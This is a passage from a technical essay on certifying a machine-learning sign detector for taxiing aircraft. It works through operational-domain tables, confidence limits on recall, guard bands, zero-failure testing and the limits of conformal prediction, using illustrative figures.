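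Teams still need to state conditions in human terms. A mechanic can keep a lens clean and a pilot can respect a speed limit, but neither can act on a description of the network's internal patterns. Ryan and McDermid show that the first version of a condition table will probably be incomplete. EASA uses "novelty" for data that reveal a missing condition. Such data lie inside every listed range but would fall outside if the ODD had another parameter, whereas an "outlier" lies outside a listed range. Suppose the sign detector fails in good light because the sign stands in front of a red hangar door. The model team should then add a row for the background and look for similar failures in conditions that seem easy to people.

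### A condition table for the sign detector

In this table, the 30 knots and 85 metres come from Pai, and the 66 metres is the reaction and braking distance calculated from his figures. All other values are illustrative. Percentages are shares of all approaches.

| Condition | System's operational domain | Network's ODD | How often | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: direction of the sun | Any | At least 25° from the camera's line of sight | Within the ODD on 90% | Calculation from position, heading and time |
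| Light: brightness at the sign | Daytime | 500 to 100,000 lux | Below 2,000 lux on 5% | Estimate from the camera's exposure |
| Visibility | At least 400 m | At least 400 m | Below 800 m on 2% | Airport weather report, which can miss local fog |
| Distance to the sign | Detection from 85 m | 66 to 85 m, with the sign at least 11 pixels wide | Evenly spread at top speed | Only with an airport map |
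| Taxi speed | Up to 30 knots | Up to 30 knots | Above 20 knots on 15% | Aircraft's own speed measurement |
| Camera angle | Within 1° of the calibrated position | Within 3° | Unknown; hardware team to collect inspection results | Mechanic, at inspections |
| Lens dirt | Daily cleaning | At most 5% of the lens covered | Unknown; hardware team to measure | Partly, from marks that stay in the same place in the image |
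| Sign wear | Airport's maintenance standard | Contrast between red and white at least 60% of a new sign's | Unknown; systems team to ask airports | None from the aircraft |

The table splits "daylight" into two rows because the sun's direction and the brightness at the sign can cause different failures. The camera's ODD is wider than the system requires, so a slightly loose mounting won't immediately take the network outside its tested conditions. Three frequencies are marked as unknown because a blank cell could suggest that the frequency doesn't matter, and a team is responsible for finding each one.

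The table also needs two rules for combinations, again illustrative:

- Below 2,000 lux, the taxi speed must not exceed 20 knots, because the camera needs a longer exposure in dim light and vibration blurs the image more.
- When visibility is below 800 metres, dirt must not cover more than 2% of the lens, because fog and dirt both reduce the sign's contrast.

The first rule is easy to check, but the second depends on a quantity the aircraft can only partly measure, so setting the limit on lens dirt at 2% in all weather would be simpler and would give the mechanics one number to follow.

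The model team can now replace the sentence it began with:

> The network misses at most 10% of images of "No Entry" signs when every condition in the table and both combination rules hold. This rate is an average over approaches that occur with the frequencies in the table. The model team makes no claim about the network's performance outside these conditions.

The model team can't support this claim until the three unknown frequencies are filled in and it has results for each kind of weather and light. But the systems team can already check much of it. Suppose a log shows an aircraft heading 95° with the sun at 100° and 8° above the horizon. If the camera points straight ahead and level, the sun is about 9° from its line of sight (author's calculation). That is well inside the excluded 25°, so both teams can see that the guarantee didn't apply. Under the original sentence, they could have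 argued about whether this was normal daylight.

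## Measuring performance, its error and the margin

Suppose the model team shows its network 1,000 images of "No Entry" signs and the network finds 920 of them. Its recall, the share of real signs it finds, is 0.92, and the requirement is 0.90. The systems team still can't tell whether the network meets the requirement, because another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different result. (This test is illustrative, as are the sign detector's other test results in the paragraphs that follow. The calculations from them are the author's own.)

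### How many trials a test contains

A confidence limit states how far the true recall could plausibly lie from the measured one. The one-sided 95% lower limit comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, gives a value at or below the true recall 95% of the time. For a large number of independent images, it is roughly:

lower limit = *r* − 1.645 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

Here *r* is the measured recall and *n* the number of images. The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution on one side. With a recall of 0.92 on 1,000 images, the lower limit is 0.906.

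The difficulty is in *n*. Images from one approach aren't independent, so twelve of them carry less information than twelve from separate approaches. The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise result. If each approach supplies *m* images, it is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation *ρ* is 0 when the results within an approach are unrelated, and 1 when the network always finds the sign in all of an approach's images or in none. For 1,000 images in groups of twelve, the correlation changes the result like this:

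| Correlation within an approach | Effective number of images | 95% lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.906 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 0.884 |
| 0.82 | 100 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 83 | 0.871 |

The lower limit reaches 0.90 only with about 500 effective images, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number below that. The formula also overstates the lower limit for small samples. Exact binomial limits are 0.904 for 1,000 images and 0.860 for 100, so a team with few effective images should use the exact method.

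Teams seldom know the correlation in advance, but they can avoid estimating it. A computer draws whole approaches at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test contained, and then recalculates the recall. It repeats this thousands of times. The value that 5% of the results fall below is an approximate lower limit that accounts for the correlation within approaches.

What counts as one trial also depends on the claim. If the model team filmed all its approaches at three airports, it may know a lot about those three, but it has only three examples of what an airport can look like.

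### Errors that more images don't remove

Some of the 1,000 labels will be wrong. Suppose 20 images are labelled "sign" although the sign is outside the frame, and the network correctly reports nothing in them. The test counts these as misses, so the true recall is 920 out of 980, or 0.939. Missing labels are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the only label errors are 30 additional signs that both the labellers and the network missed because of glare. The test leaves these signs out, so the true recall is 920 out of 1,030, or 0.893, which is below the requirement.

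Collecting ten times as many images would leave both errors the same size. The model team could find the second kind by comparing the images with a map of the airport's signs, since the map doesn't depend on what anyone can see in them.

Badly chosen test data can do as much damage. The previous section covered the mix of conditions in the data, but how often the team has used the data also matters. Suppose it tests twenty versions of the network on 1,000 independent images each, and every version has a true recall of exactly 0.90. If chance affects each result separately, the best of the twenty will score about 0.918 on average. The extra 0.018 is due to chance, so a team that reports only the best score will usually overstate the network's recall. It needs fresh images to find out how good that version is.

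A result that another team can use might therefore read as follows (again illustrative):

> The network found 920 of 1,000 sign images, a recall of 0.92. The images came from 84 approaches to 40 signs at 12 airports. Resampling whole approaches gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.875 on the recall. Two people labelled each image and checked it against the airport map. We drew the approaches at random from all those recorded within the ODD in one year, and did not use them for training or for choosing between versions.

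### One figure for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, so that an average doesn't hide poor performance in some of them.

They trained YOLOv12, a network that finds objects in images, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They tested the network on the collection's 10,000 validation images and counted each person in an image as one trial. The intervals in this table are the author's own calculation and assume that the trials are independent.

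| Situation | People found | People present | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 0.581 | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 0.227 | 0.08 to 0.45 |

The exact interval for 5 out of 22 runs from 0.078 to 0.454. The network would have only a 2.5% chance of finding five or more of the 22 people if its true recall were 0.078, and the same chance of finding five or fewer if it were 0.454. The interval lies far below the pooled recall, so 22 people are enough to show that the network does worse in fog, provided they are independent trials.

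The 22 people may not be independent samples, since people walk in groups. Herd and colleagues don't report how many images they came from. Suppose the 22 stood in five groups, and the network found everyone in one group and nobody in the others. The evidence would then amount to one success in five, with an exact interval of 0.005 to 0.716 (author's calculation), which includes the pooled figure of 0.653.

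The method itself has four steps. Engineers divide the ODD into situations. They count successes and failures in each, and turn the counts into an estimate with an explicit uncertainty. Finally, they weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure. For the estimate, the paper uses Subjective Logic, a system for calculating with degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With the paper's usual settings, it comes down to two short formulas for *s* successes in *n* trials:

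estimate = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*n* + 2)

In fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate is 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.083. In clear daylight, the uncertainty is 0.0005. The 1 and 2 added in the formula represent a starting assumption that success and failure are equally likely, and they matter only when there is little data. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, which the network missed. A plain count gives a recall of zero, but the formula gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which describes a single observation more fairly. When the researchers tried pessimistic and optimistic starting assumptions instead, the 0.25 estimate for fog moved only between 0.22 and 0.28.

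The weighted overall estimate for people was 0.6532, the same as the pooled estimate, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The two estimates agree because the weights came from the same images. A team that expects more fog than the data set contains would have to supply its own weights, which would give a lower estimate.

Herd and colleagues use fog at dawn or dusk as an example of conditions where recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is high. However, a recall of 0.25 hardly looks adequate, and even the upper end of the exact interval would fail most requirements. Their advice to keep the component out of those conditions, or to collect more data there first, is still sensible.

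### When results land in the wrong situation

The method depends on knowing which situation each result belongs to. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving up to half of the clear-daylight results into snow at night or into fog at dawn. The snow estimate, which was based on plenty of data, rose moderately, but the fog estimate rose visibly even when they moved only a few results.

The fog estimate, calculated with the paper's formulas, is sensitive to errors in the weather labels. If such errors put just 1% of the clear-daylight results into the fog group, the group would gain 42 trials, about 27 of them successes. The count would go from 5 successes in 22 trials to 32 in 64, and the estimate would double from 0.25 to 0.50 (author's calculation).

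Under Herd and colleagues' formula, uncertainty falls whenever *n* rises, even if the new results are misplaced. In this example, it drops from 0.083 to 0.030 as the fog estimate becomes wrong. But Herd and colleagues claim that uncertainty increases as more misplaced evidence arrives, so the result won't look falsely precise.

When the situation is uncertain, the method splits each result between the possible situations. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count of failures in rain and 0.2 to the count in dry weather. This is reasonable, but it still mixes results from the two situations. The paper's simulated test doesn't show how much this matters, because the situation was never in doubt. In that test, the method recovered the true failure rates in eight situations over 5,000 cycles.

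For the sign detector, the effect could be large. Suppose someone wrongly sorts 10% of each group in the illustrative set of 900 images in good light and 100 facing a low sun. The low-sun group then contains 90 low-sun images and 90 in good light. Its measured recall is 66%, but the true recall in low sun is 36%. The good-light figure barely changes, from 96% to 95%. Sorting errors distort recall most for rare, difficult conditions because so many of the images in those groups come from common, easy ones. The model team should check every image in its smallest groups by hand, which takes little time because there are so few.

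Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It never discounts old results, so it can lag behind a network whose performance is getting worse. It treats missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead. When there are many conditions, most combinations of them have too few results to support a conclusion.

### What a test without failures supports

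The component target, 2 failures in 10,000 approaches, needs a different calculation, because a good component may not fail at all during the test. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent approach, the probability of no failures in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

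For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people. The 3 changes with the confidence level and becomes 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* also covers other confidence levels.

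To support a bound of 2 failures in 10,000 approaches, the model team needs 3 / 0.0002, or 15,000, independent approaches in which the sign detector doesn't fail. If it fails once, the team needs about 23,700 approaches in total, and if it fails twice, about 31,500 (author's calculation).

A component that meets the target can easily fail this test. By Pai's formula, a component with a miss rate of 0.1 and independent misses fails at a quarter of the allowed rate, but it has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. The teams should decide before the test how many approaches they will run and how many failures they will allow. If they extend the test whenever the result disappoints them, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

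The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages. If 1,500 of the 15,000 approaches faced a low sun, having no failures among them supports only a claim of at most 2 failures in 1,000 for low sun, ten times the overall target.

A count of zero failures also depends on how thoroughly people checked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. Similarly, a reader of this test should ask how it would detect a missed sign. If people listed the signs by watching the same video, a sign lost in glare would be left off the list, and missing it would not count as a failure. For target failure rates much lower than this one, no realistic number of trials is enough.

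### Where 26,393 comes from

Pai also gives a sample size, but for the miss rate on single images. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far the average of independent, bounded measurements can stray from its true value. For *n* images and a tolerance *ε*, it gives:

P(the measured and true miss rates differ by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nε*²)

To keep this probability below a chosen *δ*, the team needs at least ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²) images. Pai chooses *δ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.012, which requires at least 26,393 images.

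Pai limits the true miss rate to 0.124 and the measured miss rate to 0.1. He sets the tolerance at half the difference as a margin of safety, which quadruples the sample size from about 6,600.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, so it does not account for results varying less when the miss rate is near 0.1 than when it is near 0.5. Pai says his figure is pessimistic for this reason and suggests using the normal approximation instead. Assuming a miss rate of 0.1, that gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and probability (author's calculation).

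Both methods require independent images. If twelve images from each approach have a correlation of 0.82, the team needs ten times as many images as it would if they were independent. The team still needs a separate test of 15,000 approaches for the component target.

### Accepting a result only when it clears the requirement

Engineers who measure physical parts also have to compare an uncertain result with a fixed limit. JCGM (2012), an international committee that publishes guides on measurement, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The guard band is the distance between them.

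Without a guard band, a part measured right at the limit can be accepted even though it has about a 50% chance of being outside it. JCGM calls this rule simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the customer share the consequences of wrong decisions. With a guard band, the customer accepts fewer bad parts but the producer discards more good ones.

Police use a guard band above the limit, rather than below it, to avoid punishing innocent drivers. In JCGM's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, the police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is at least 107 km/h.

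A guard band is usually as wide as the expanded uncertainty *U*, which is twice the standard uncertainty. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, an international association of laboratory accreditors, lists the risk of wrongly accepting a part at several widths. This table applies these widths to the measured recall of 0.92 on 1,000 independent images, where *U* is 0.017 (author's calculation).

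| Guard band | Highest risk of wrongly accepting | Recall minus guard band | Meets 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.920 | Yes |
| 0.83 *U* | 5% | 0.906 | Yes |
| *U* | 2.5% | 0.903 | Yes |
| 1.5 *U* | 0.16% | 0.894 | No |

The same network can pass or fail depending on the decision rule, so ILAC expects both parties to agree on the rule before measurement begins. The systems team should choose it, because that team bears the consequences if a network is wrongly accepted.

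The international standard *Statistical methods* counts sampling variation as part of measurement uncertainty, so the same reasoning applies to a recall figure. If correlation leaves only 100 effective images, the 5% rule gives 0.875 and the network fails. Its recall may well be 0.92, but the test was too small to show it. ILAC allows laboratories to report such a result as a "conditional pass". For a safety requirement, the systems team should treat it as a reason to collect more data. At the same correlation, about 5,000 images from some 420 approaches would be enough if the recall stayed at 0.92.

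ILAC warns that some published limits already contain a guard band, which makes adding another unnecessary. Pai's 0.90 is such a limit, because his requirement for the true recall is 0.876. Suppose the network had scored 0.905 on 1,000 independent images, with a lower limit of 0.890. It would fail if the true recall had to be at least 0.90, but it passes under Pai's scheme because 0.890 is above 0.876. The limit record therefore has to state whether its limit already contains a guard band. With only 100 effective images, even the score of 0.92 fails under either requirement, since its lower limit of 0.875 is just below 0.876 and the exact limit of 0.860 is well below it.

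### Margin for error, drift and the unknown

A guard band covers only the measurement error that the team has calculated. JCGM assumes that whoever takes the measurement has already corrected every significant systematic error they know of, so the model team has to deal with its wrong labels before it sets the guard band.

Drift, a gradual change in the conditions or the equipment, needs a separate margin. Test results alone can't determine it because they all predate the change, but the systems team can often estimate the effect. In the illustrative set, recall is 60 percentage points lower in low sun than in good light, so each percentage-point increase in the share of low-sun approaches lowers overall recall by 0.006. If that share rises from 10% to 12%, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.888.

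A margin for unknown conditions is harder to justify. Suppose the network misses every sign in some condition that nobody has thought of, and that this condition occurs on one approach in 1,000. It would lower a recall of 0.92 to about 0.919, a drop too small to detect in a test of 1,000 images. Yet the component would fail on 10 approaches in 10,000, five times the target. Raising the required recall by a few points wouldn't help, because the network would still miss every sign in that condition. The systems team needs some other protection against it, such as the pilot's own lookout.

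### Adding margins together

Suppose, for illustration, that three things can turn the sign detector's camera away from its calibrated position. The mounting can be off by 0.6°, the calibration can be off by 0.5°, and the bracket can bend by 0.4°. The condition table in the previous section allows 1° in total.

If all three errors reach their limits in the same direction, the camera is off by 1.5°. If they are independent and equally likely to go either way, they will rarely line up like this. Engineers then often square the errors, add the squares and take the square root:

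√(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.88°

The hardware team would reject the design using the simple sum and accept it using the root-sum-square. The simple sum is a bound if the three limits hold. The root-sum-square holds only with some probability, and all three figures must be stated at the same level, such as two standard deviations. It also fails if one event causes several errors. For example, a hard landing could both shift the mounting and bend the bracket.

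The root-sum-square is usually the wrong way to combine error allowances for recall. Suppose the team measures a recall of 0.92 and allows 0.014 for sampling error, 0.012 for drift and 0.006 for signs that the labels missed. The root-sum-square of these allowances is 0.019, which leaves 0.901, so the network passes. Their simple sum is 0.032, which leaves 0.888, so it fails. Only the sampling error is equally likely to go in either direction. Drift towards more low sun and signs missing from the labels both lower the true recall, so the team should add those two allowances in full.

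### Margins that two teams count, or none

Two teams can also allow for the same error twice when one hands a requirement to the other. Suppose the systems team starts from Pai's 0.124, subtracts 0.024 for measurement error and tells the model team that the miss rate must be at most 0.1. The model team takes 0.1 as the limit on the true rate and subtracts its own sampling error. With 1,000 independent test images, it would then accept only a measured rate of about 0.085 or less. It would reject a network that measured 0.09, even though that network's upper limit is 0.105, which is below 0.124. The teams may then spend months on improvements that the safety target doesn't require.

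The opposite mistake, in which neither team subtracts the sampling error, is worse. The systems team passes on 0.124 and expects the model team to subtract the error. The model team assumes the systems team already has, and accepts a network that measured 0.12. The network's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.137. Even with independent misses, the component would then fail on about 3.8 approaches in 10,000, nearly twice the target.

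Pai's own margin needs an owner too. He leaves 0.024 between the true and the measured limit, but his sample size limits the measurement error to 0.012. He doesn't assign the other 0.012 to anything. It happens to be the amount by which recall falls when low sun goes from 10% to 12% of approaches, so the systems team could reserve it for drift. The limit record might then divide the margin like this, with Pai's two limits and an illustrative allocation between them:

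| Entry | Miss rate per image | Responsible team |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable true rate | 0.124 | Systems |
| Allowance for drift, up to 12% low sun | 0.012 | Systems, which tracks the share of low-sun approaches |
| Allowance for measurement error | 0.012 | Model, which chooses the sample size |
| Highest acceptable measured rate | 0.100 | Model |
| Allowance for unknown conditions | None | Systems, which has to protect against them by other means |

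## Deciding whether a worst case needs a proof

A margin makes a measured number more cautious, but it can't turn that number into a maximum. Suppose the hardware team reports that 99.9% of a network's answers arrive within 35 milliseconds, and the camera delivers 30 images a second. Of the network's 108,000 answers an hour, about 108 will take longer than 35 milliseconds. That is nearly two a minute, so a systems engineer can't treat 35 milliseconds as the limit.

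Answers in use can also be slower than the slowest one in a test. In the example from the first section, the slowest of 10,000 images took 38 milliseconds. If the next image comes from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 10,001, so it has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being the slowest yet. At that rate, about 11 answers an hour would take longer than 38 milliseconds (author's calculation). Testing a million images would reduce the rate of answers slower than the test's slowest to about one every nine hours.

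Neither test shows how much slower those answers will be. An overheated computer might take 45 milliseconds or two seconds to answer, and if it never overheated during the test, the data don't show which.

### Five reasons to ask for a bound

The systems team should ask for a proven or enforced bound when a single exceedance can cause harm and no fallback can prevent it. If the sign detector misses one image, eleven more follow, and the pilot is also looking out. The automatic braking that Pai leaves out of his analysis has fewer safeguards. If one wrong signal could apply the brakes at full force, a cabin attendant might fall before anyone could react.

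Even then, a low enough rate may be acceptable, and aviation expresses its strictest safety targets as rates. But the more serious the harm, the lower the acceptable rate, and some rates are too low for any test to demonstrate, which is a second reason to ask for a bound.

Test statistics also don't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, who can search for a rare image that the network gets wrong and present it every time. The National Academies report describes stickers and other changes to real objects that have fooled vision systems. It also says that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a public benchmark for resistance to attacks. A low miss rate on ordinary signs therefore doesn't show that the network will recognize a sign that a vandal has altered.

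The input distribution may also shift. A new mix of weather and light changes a measured rate, but not a bound that holds for every input in the ODD. Developers often simulate scenes that are rare or dangerous to film, and the National Academies report also warns that performance can drop when the network is used in real ones.

Another team may use a worst-case figure as a premise in a proof. Suppose the systems team proves that the alert always comes in time, provided that each of the component's twelve answers during an approach takes at most 100 milliseconds. If 100 milliseconds is really a 99.9th percentile, as many as 1.2% of approaches could include a late answer. The proof doesn't cover those approaches, and 1.2% is 60 times the component's failure target. A reviewer who checks only the proof's logic won't notice, because the error is in the premise.

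If any one of these reasons applies, a measured distribution can't be used as a worst case. If nobody can supply a bound, the systems team has to change the design or narrow the claim.

### When measurement is enough

Measurement works best when the requirement is a rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give several examples, such as the probability that a reactor's emergency shutdown fails when needed. The acceptable failure rate need not be tiny. They suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, because the human work it replaces is also prone to failure.

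The sample must also represent actual use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

The sign detector's component target meets the first condition, since it allows 2 failures in 10,000 approaches. It is also feasible to test, which would require 15,000 independent approaches without a failure (see the previous section). Based on Pai's figures, there are about 1.2 seconds per approach to collect twelve answers at top taxiing speed, so a computer could play back all 15,000 in about five hours (author's calculation). Collecting recordings that represent real taxiing would take far longer.

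Simulated approaches would be cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But such tests leave doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right. If the simulator draws glare incorrectly, every simulated approach with glare will contain the same error, however many are run.

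### One failure in a billion hours

Some targets are far stricter than the sign detector's. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, is about software that must fail less than once in 10 million hours. As with Pai's network, the randomness in the software's failures comes from its inputs.

If the failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three works for hours as well as for approaches. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence, a team therefore needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft would take about 340,000 years to fly them, and 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years. (The fleet is illustrative and the calculation the author's own.)

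Butler and Finelli calculate that software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure in a test. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli also examine three ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault found and extrapolate the improvement in the failure rate. They tried this with published data on six programs. For one of them, programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the extrapolated failure rate was low enough, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

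Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Pai's binomial formula has the same weakness, as an earlier section showed. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. A team can't establish independence through long testing either, because if versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no shared failure.

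The last way is to test faster than real time, which helps with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing. The sign detector is closer to the slow system if a team counts approaches as inputs, since an aircraft passes only about two "No Entry" signs per flight.

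Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. An observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it this probability of surviving another *t* hours:

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure. This is less than the 3 billion hours needed for 95% confidence, because even odds are a weaker requirement, but it is equally impractical.

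A target of one failure in a billion hours can be reasonable even though no test can show that a product meets it. At that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Some readers later thought Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011 they replied that they had never proposed one, and that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. They also objected to engineers who used their argument to defend certification without numerical evidence. By then, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail on at most one demand in a billion, a target a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's some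 20 years before.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. Herd and colleagues likewise call it impractical to show by mileage alone that autonomous cars rarely cause catastrophes.

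According to Butler and Finelli, a team can either relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or stop claiming that tests support it. A systems team can sometimes relax the requirement on the learned component without relaxing it on the whole system. In the braking example, simple logic could block braking unless a second, independent source also indicated a sign ahead. The systems team would then need to prove the logic correct and test how often the two sources fail together, but the network's target could stay at a level that the model team can measure.

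### What prior evidence can add

Relying on test results alone requires three billion hours of testing. Assessors usually also know things like how the developers worked and how similar products have performed. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a "prior", which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But few assessors have evidence for a complete prior.

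Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. The method then gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those probabilities. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive that result for software that acts on demand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the approach to autonomous vehicles, combining road tests with evidence from design and verification.

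For the sign detector, suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the component fails on at most 1 approach in 10,000, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The safety target is 2 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the 10% just above 2 in 10,000, where a bad component is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* approaches without a failure:

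confidence in the target = 0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.9998^*n*)

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 approaches, half the usual 15,000. The saving depends on how confident the assessor was at the start (the starting figures are illustrative and the calculations the author's own):

| Confidence before testing that at most 1 approach in 10,000 fails | Failure-free approaches needed for 95% confidence in the target |
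|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The comparison with 15,000 is rough because this 95% describes the assessor's belief, while the earlier 95% describes how often a method gives a correct limit. Still, an assessor who starts at 95% needs no test, and one who starts at 50% needs nearly twice the usual number of approaches. The assessor therefore has to justify the starting belief as carefully as the test.

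Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a development method's past successes could usually provide enough confidence in its next product. If a method has produced ten successful products in a row, their formula still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even that assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A team that retrains its network faces the same difficulty when it wants to use the old version's record as evidence for the new one.

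Salako and Muhammad show how much an unsupported prior can contribute to a reliability claim. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure support a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. They then keep only the total probability that the prior gives to each of three ranges and assume the worst arrangement within them. In one version of this calculation, the same claim requires 46,861 demands without failure. The tenfold difference comes from details of the uniform prior for which an assessor may have no evidence.

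A single failure can also invalidate the claim. In the sign detector example, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is between zero and 1 in 10,000, so the least favourable prior may put all of that 90% on zero. A component with zero failure probability never fails, so one failure rules it out. Confidence in the target then drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.

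Salako and Muhammad explain that, to avoid this, an assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. It is easy to accept that a network is not perfect, because vision systems built with machine learning never will be, according to the National Academies report. But this also removes an advantage that ordinary software can have. When assessors have good reason to think that a program may contain no faults, a long run without failures can make them increasingly confident that it will never fail.

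The method doesn't remove the problem of correlated trials. Salako and Muhammad report earlier findings that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

Poor records can mislead a cautious assessor as well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in an autonomous car that can fail by intervening in a manoeuvre needlessly or by staying inactive when it should intervene. They find that a log that doesn't distinguish the two failures can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret it conservatively. The sign detector's service log should therefore record missed signs and false alerts separately.

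Judging the monitor's interventions is also difficult. If the car brakes and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The sign detector is easier to judge, because an airport map shows whether the sign was there.

### Why conformal prediction promises only an average

Conformal prediction seems to avoid these difficulties because it gives a mathematical guarantee without a prior and works with any network. The model team takes labelled images that were not used in training and scores how badly each image's correct label fits the network's output. It then chooses a threshold from these scores. For 90% coverage with 999 images, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. In operation, the component returns every label that scores no higher than the threshold, which may be "sign", "no sign", both or,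 occasionally, neither.

The guarantee uses the same ranking argument as the false maximum of 38 milliseconds. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and if it is, the returned labels include the correct one.

But this 90% is an average over all images. If one image in ten faces a low sun, as in the illustrative test set from the first section, a detector could meet it with 96% coverage in good light and 36% facing a low sun. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 independent calibration images, a particular detector's true coverage usually lies within about two percentage points of 90% (author's calculation).

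The model team can calibrate separately on low-sun images, which gives 90% coverage for them too, but only on average. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual image unless its answers are too broad to be useful.

Calibrating each group separately also takes a lot of data when the allowed error rate is low. To guarantee that the returned labels will be wrong in at most 2 cases out of 10,000, the team needs at least 4,999 independent examples from each group (author's calculation). With fewer, it can meet the guarantee only by always returning both "sign" and "no sign", which is no use to a pilot.

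The ranking argument fails if conditions shift or if someone chooses the inputs, because the new image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images. A systems team should therefore treat conformal coverage as a rate that holds for a particular mix of conditions, not as a worst-case bound.

### Whether anyone can specify a sign

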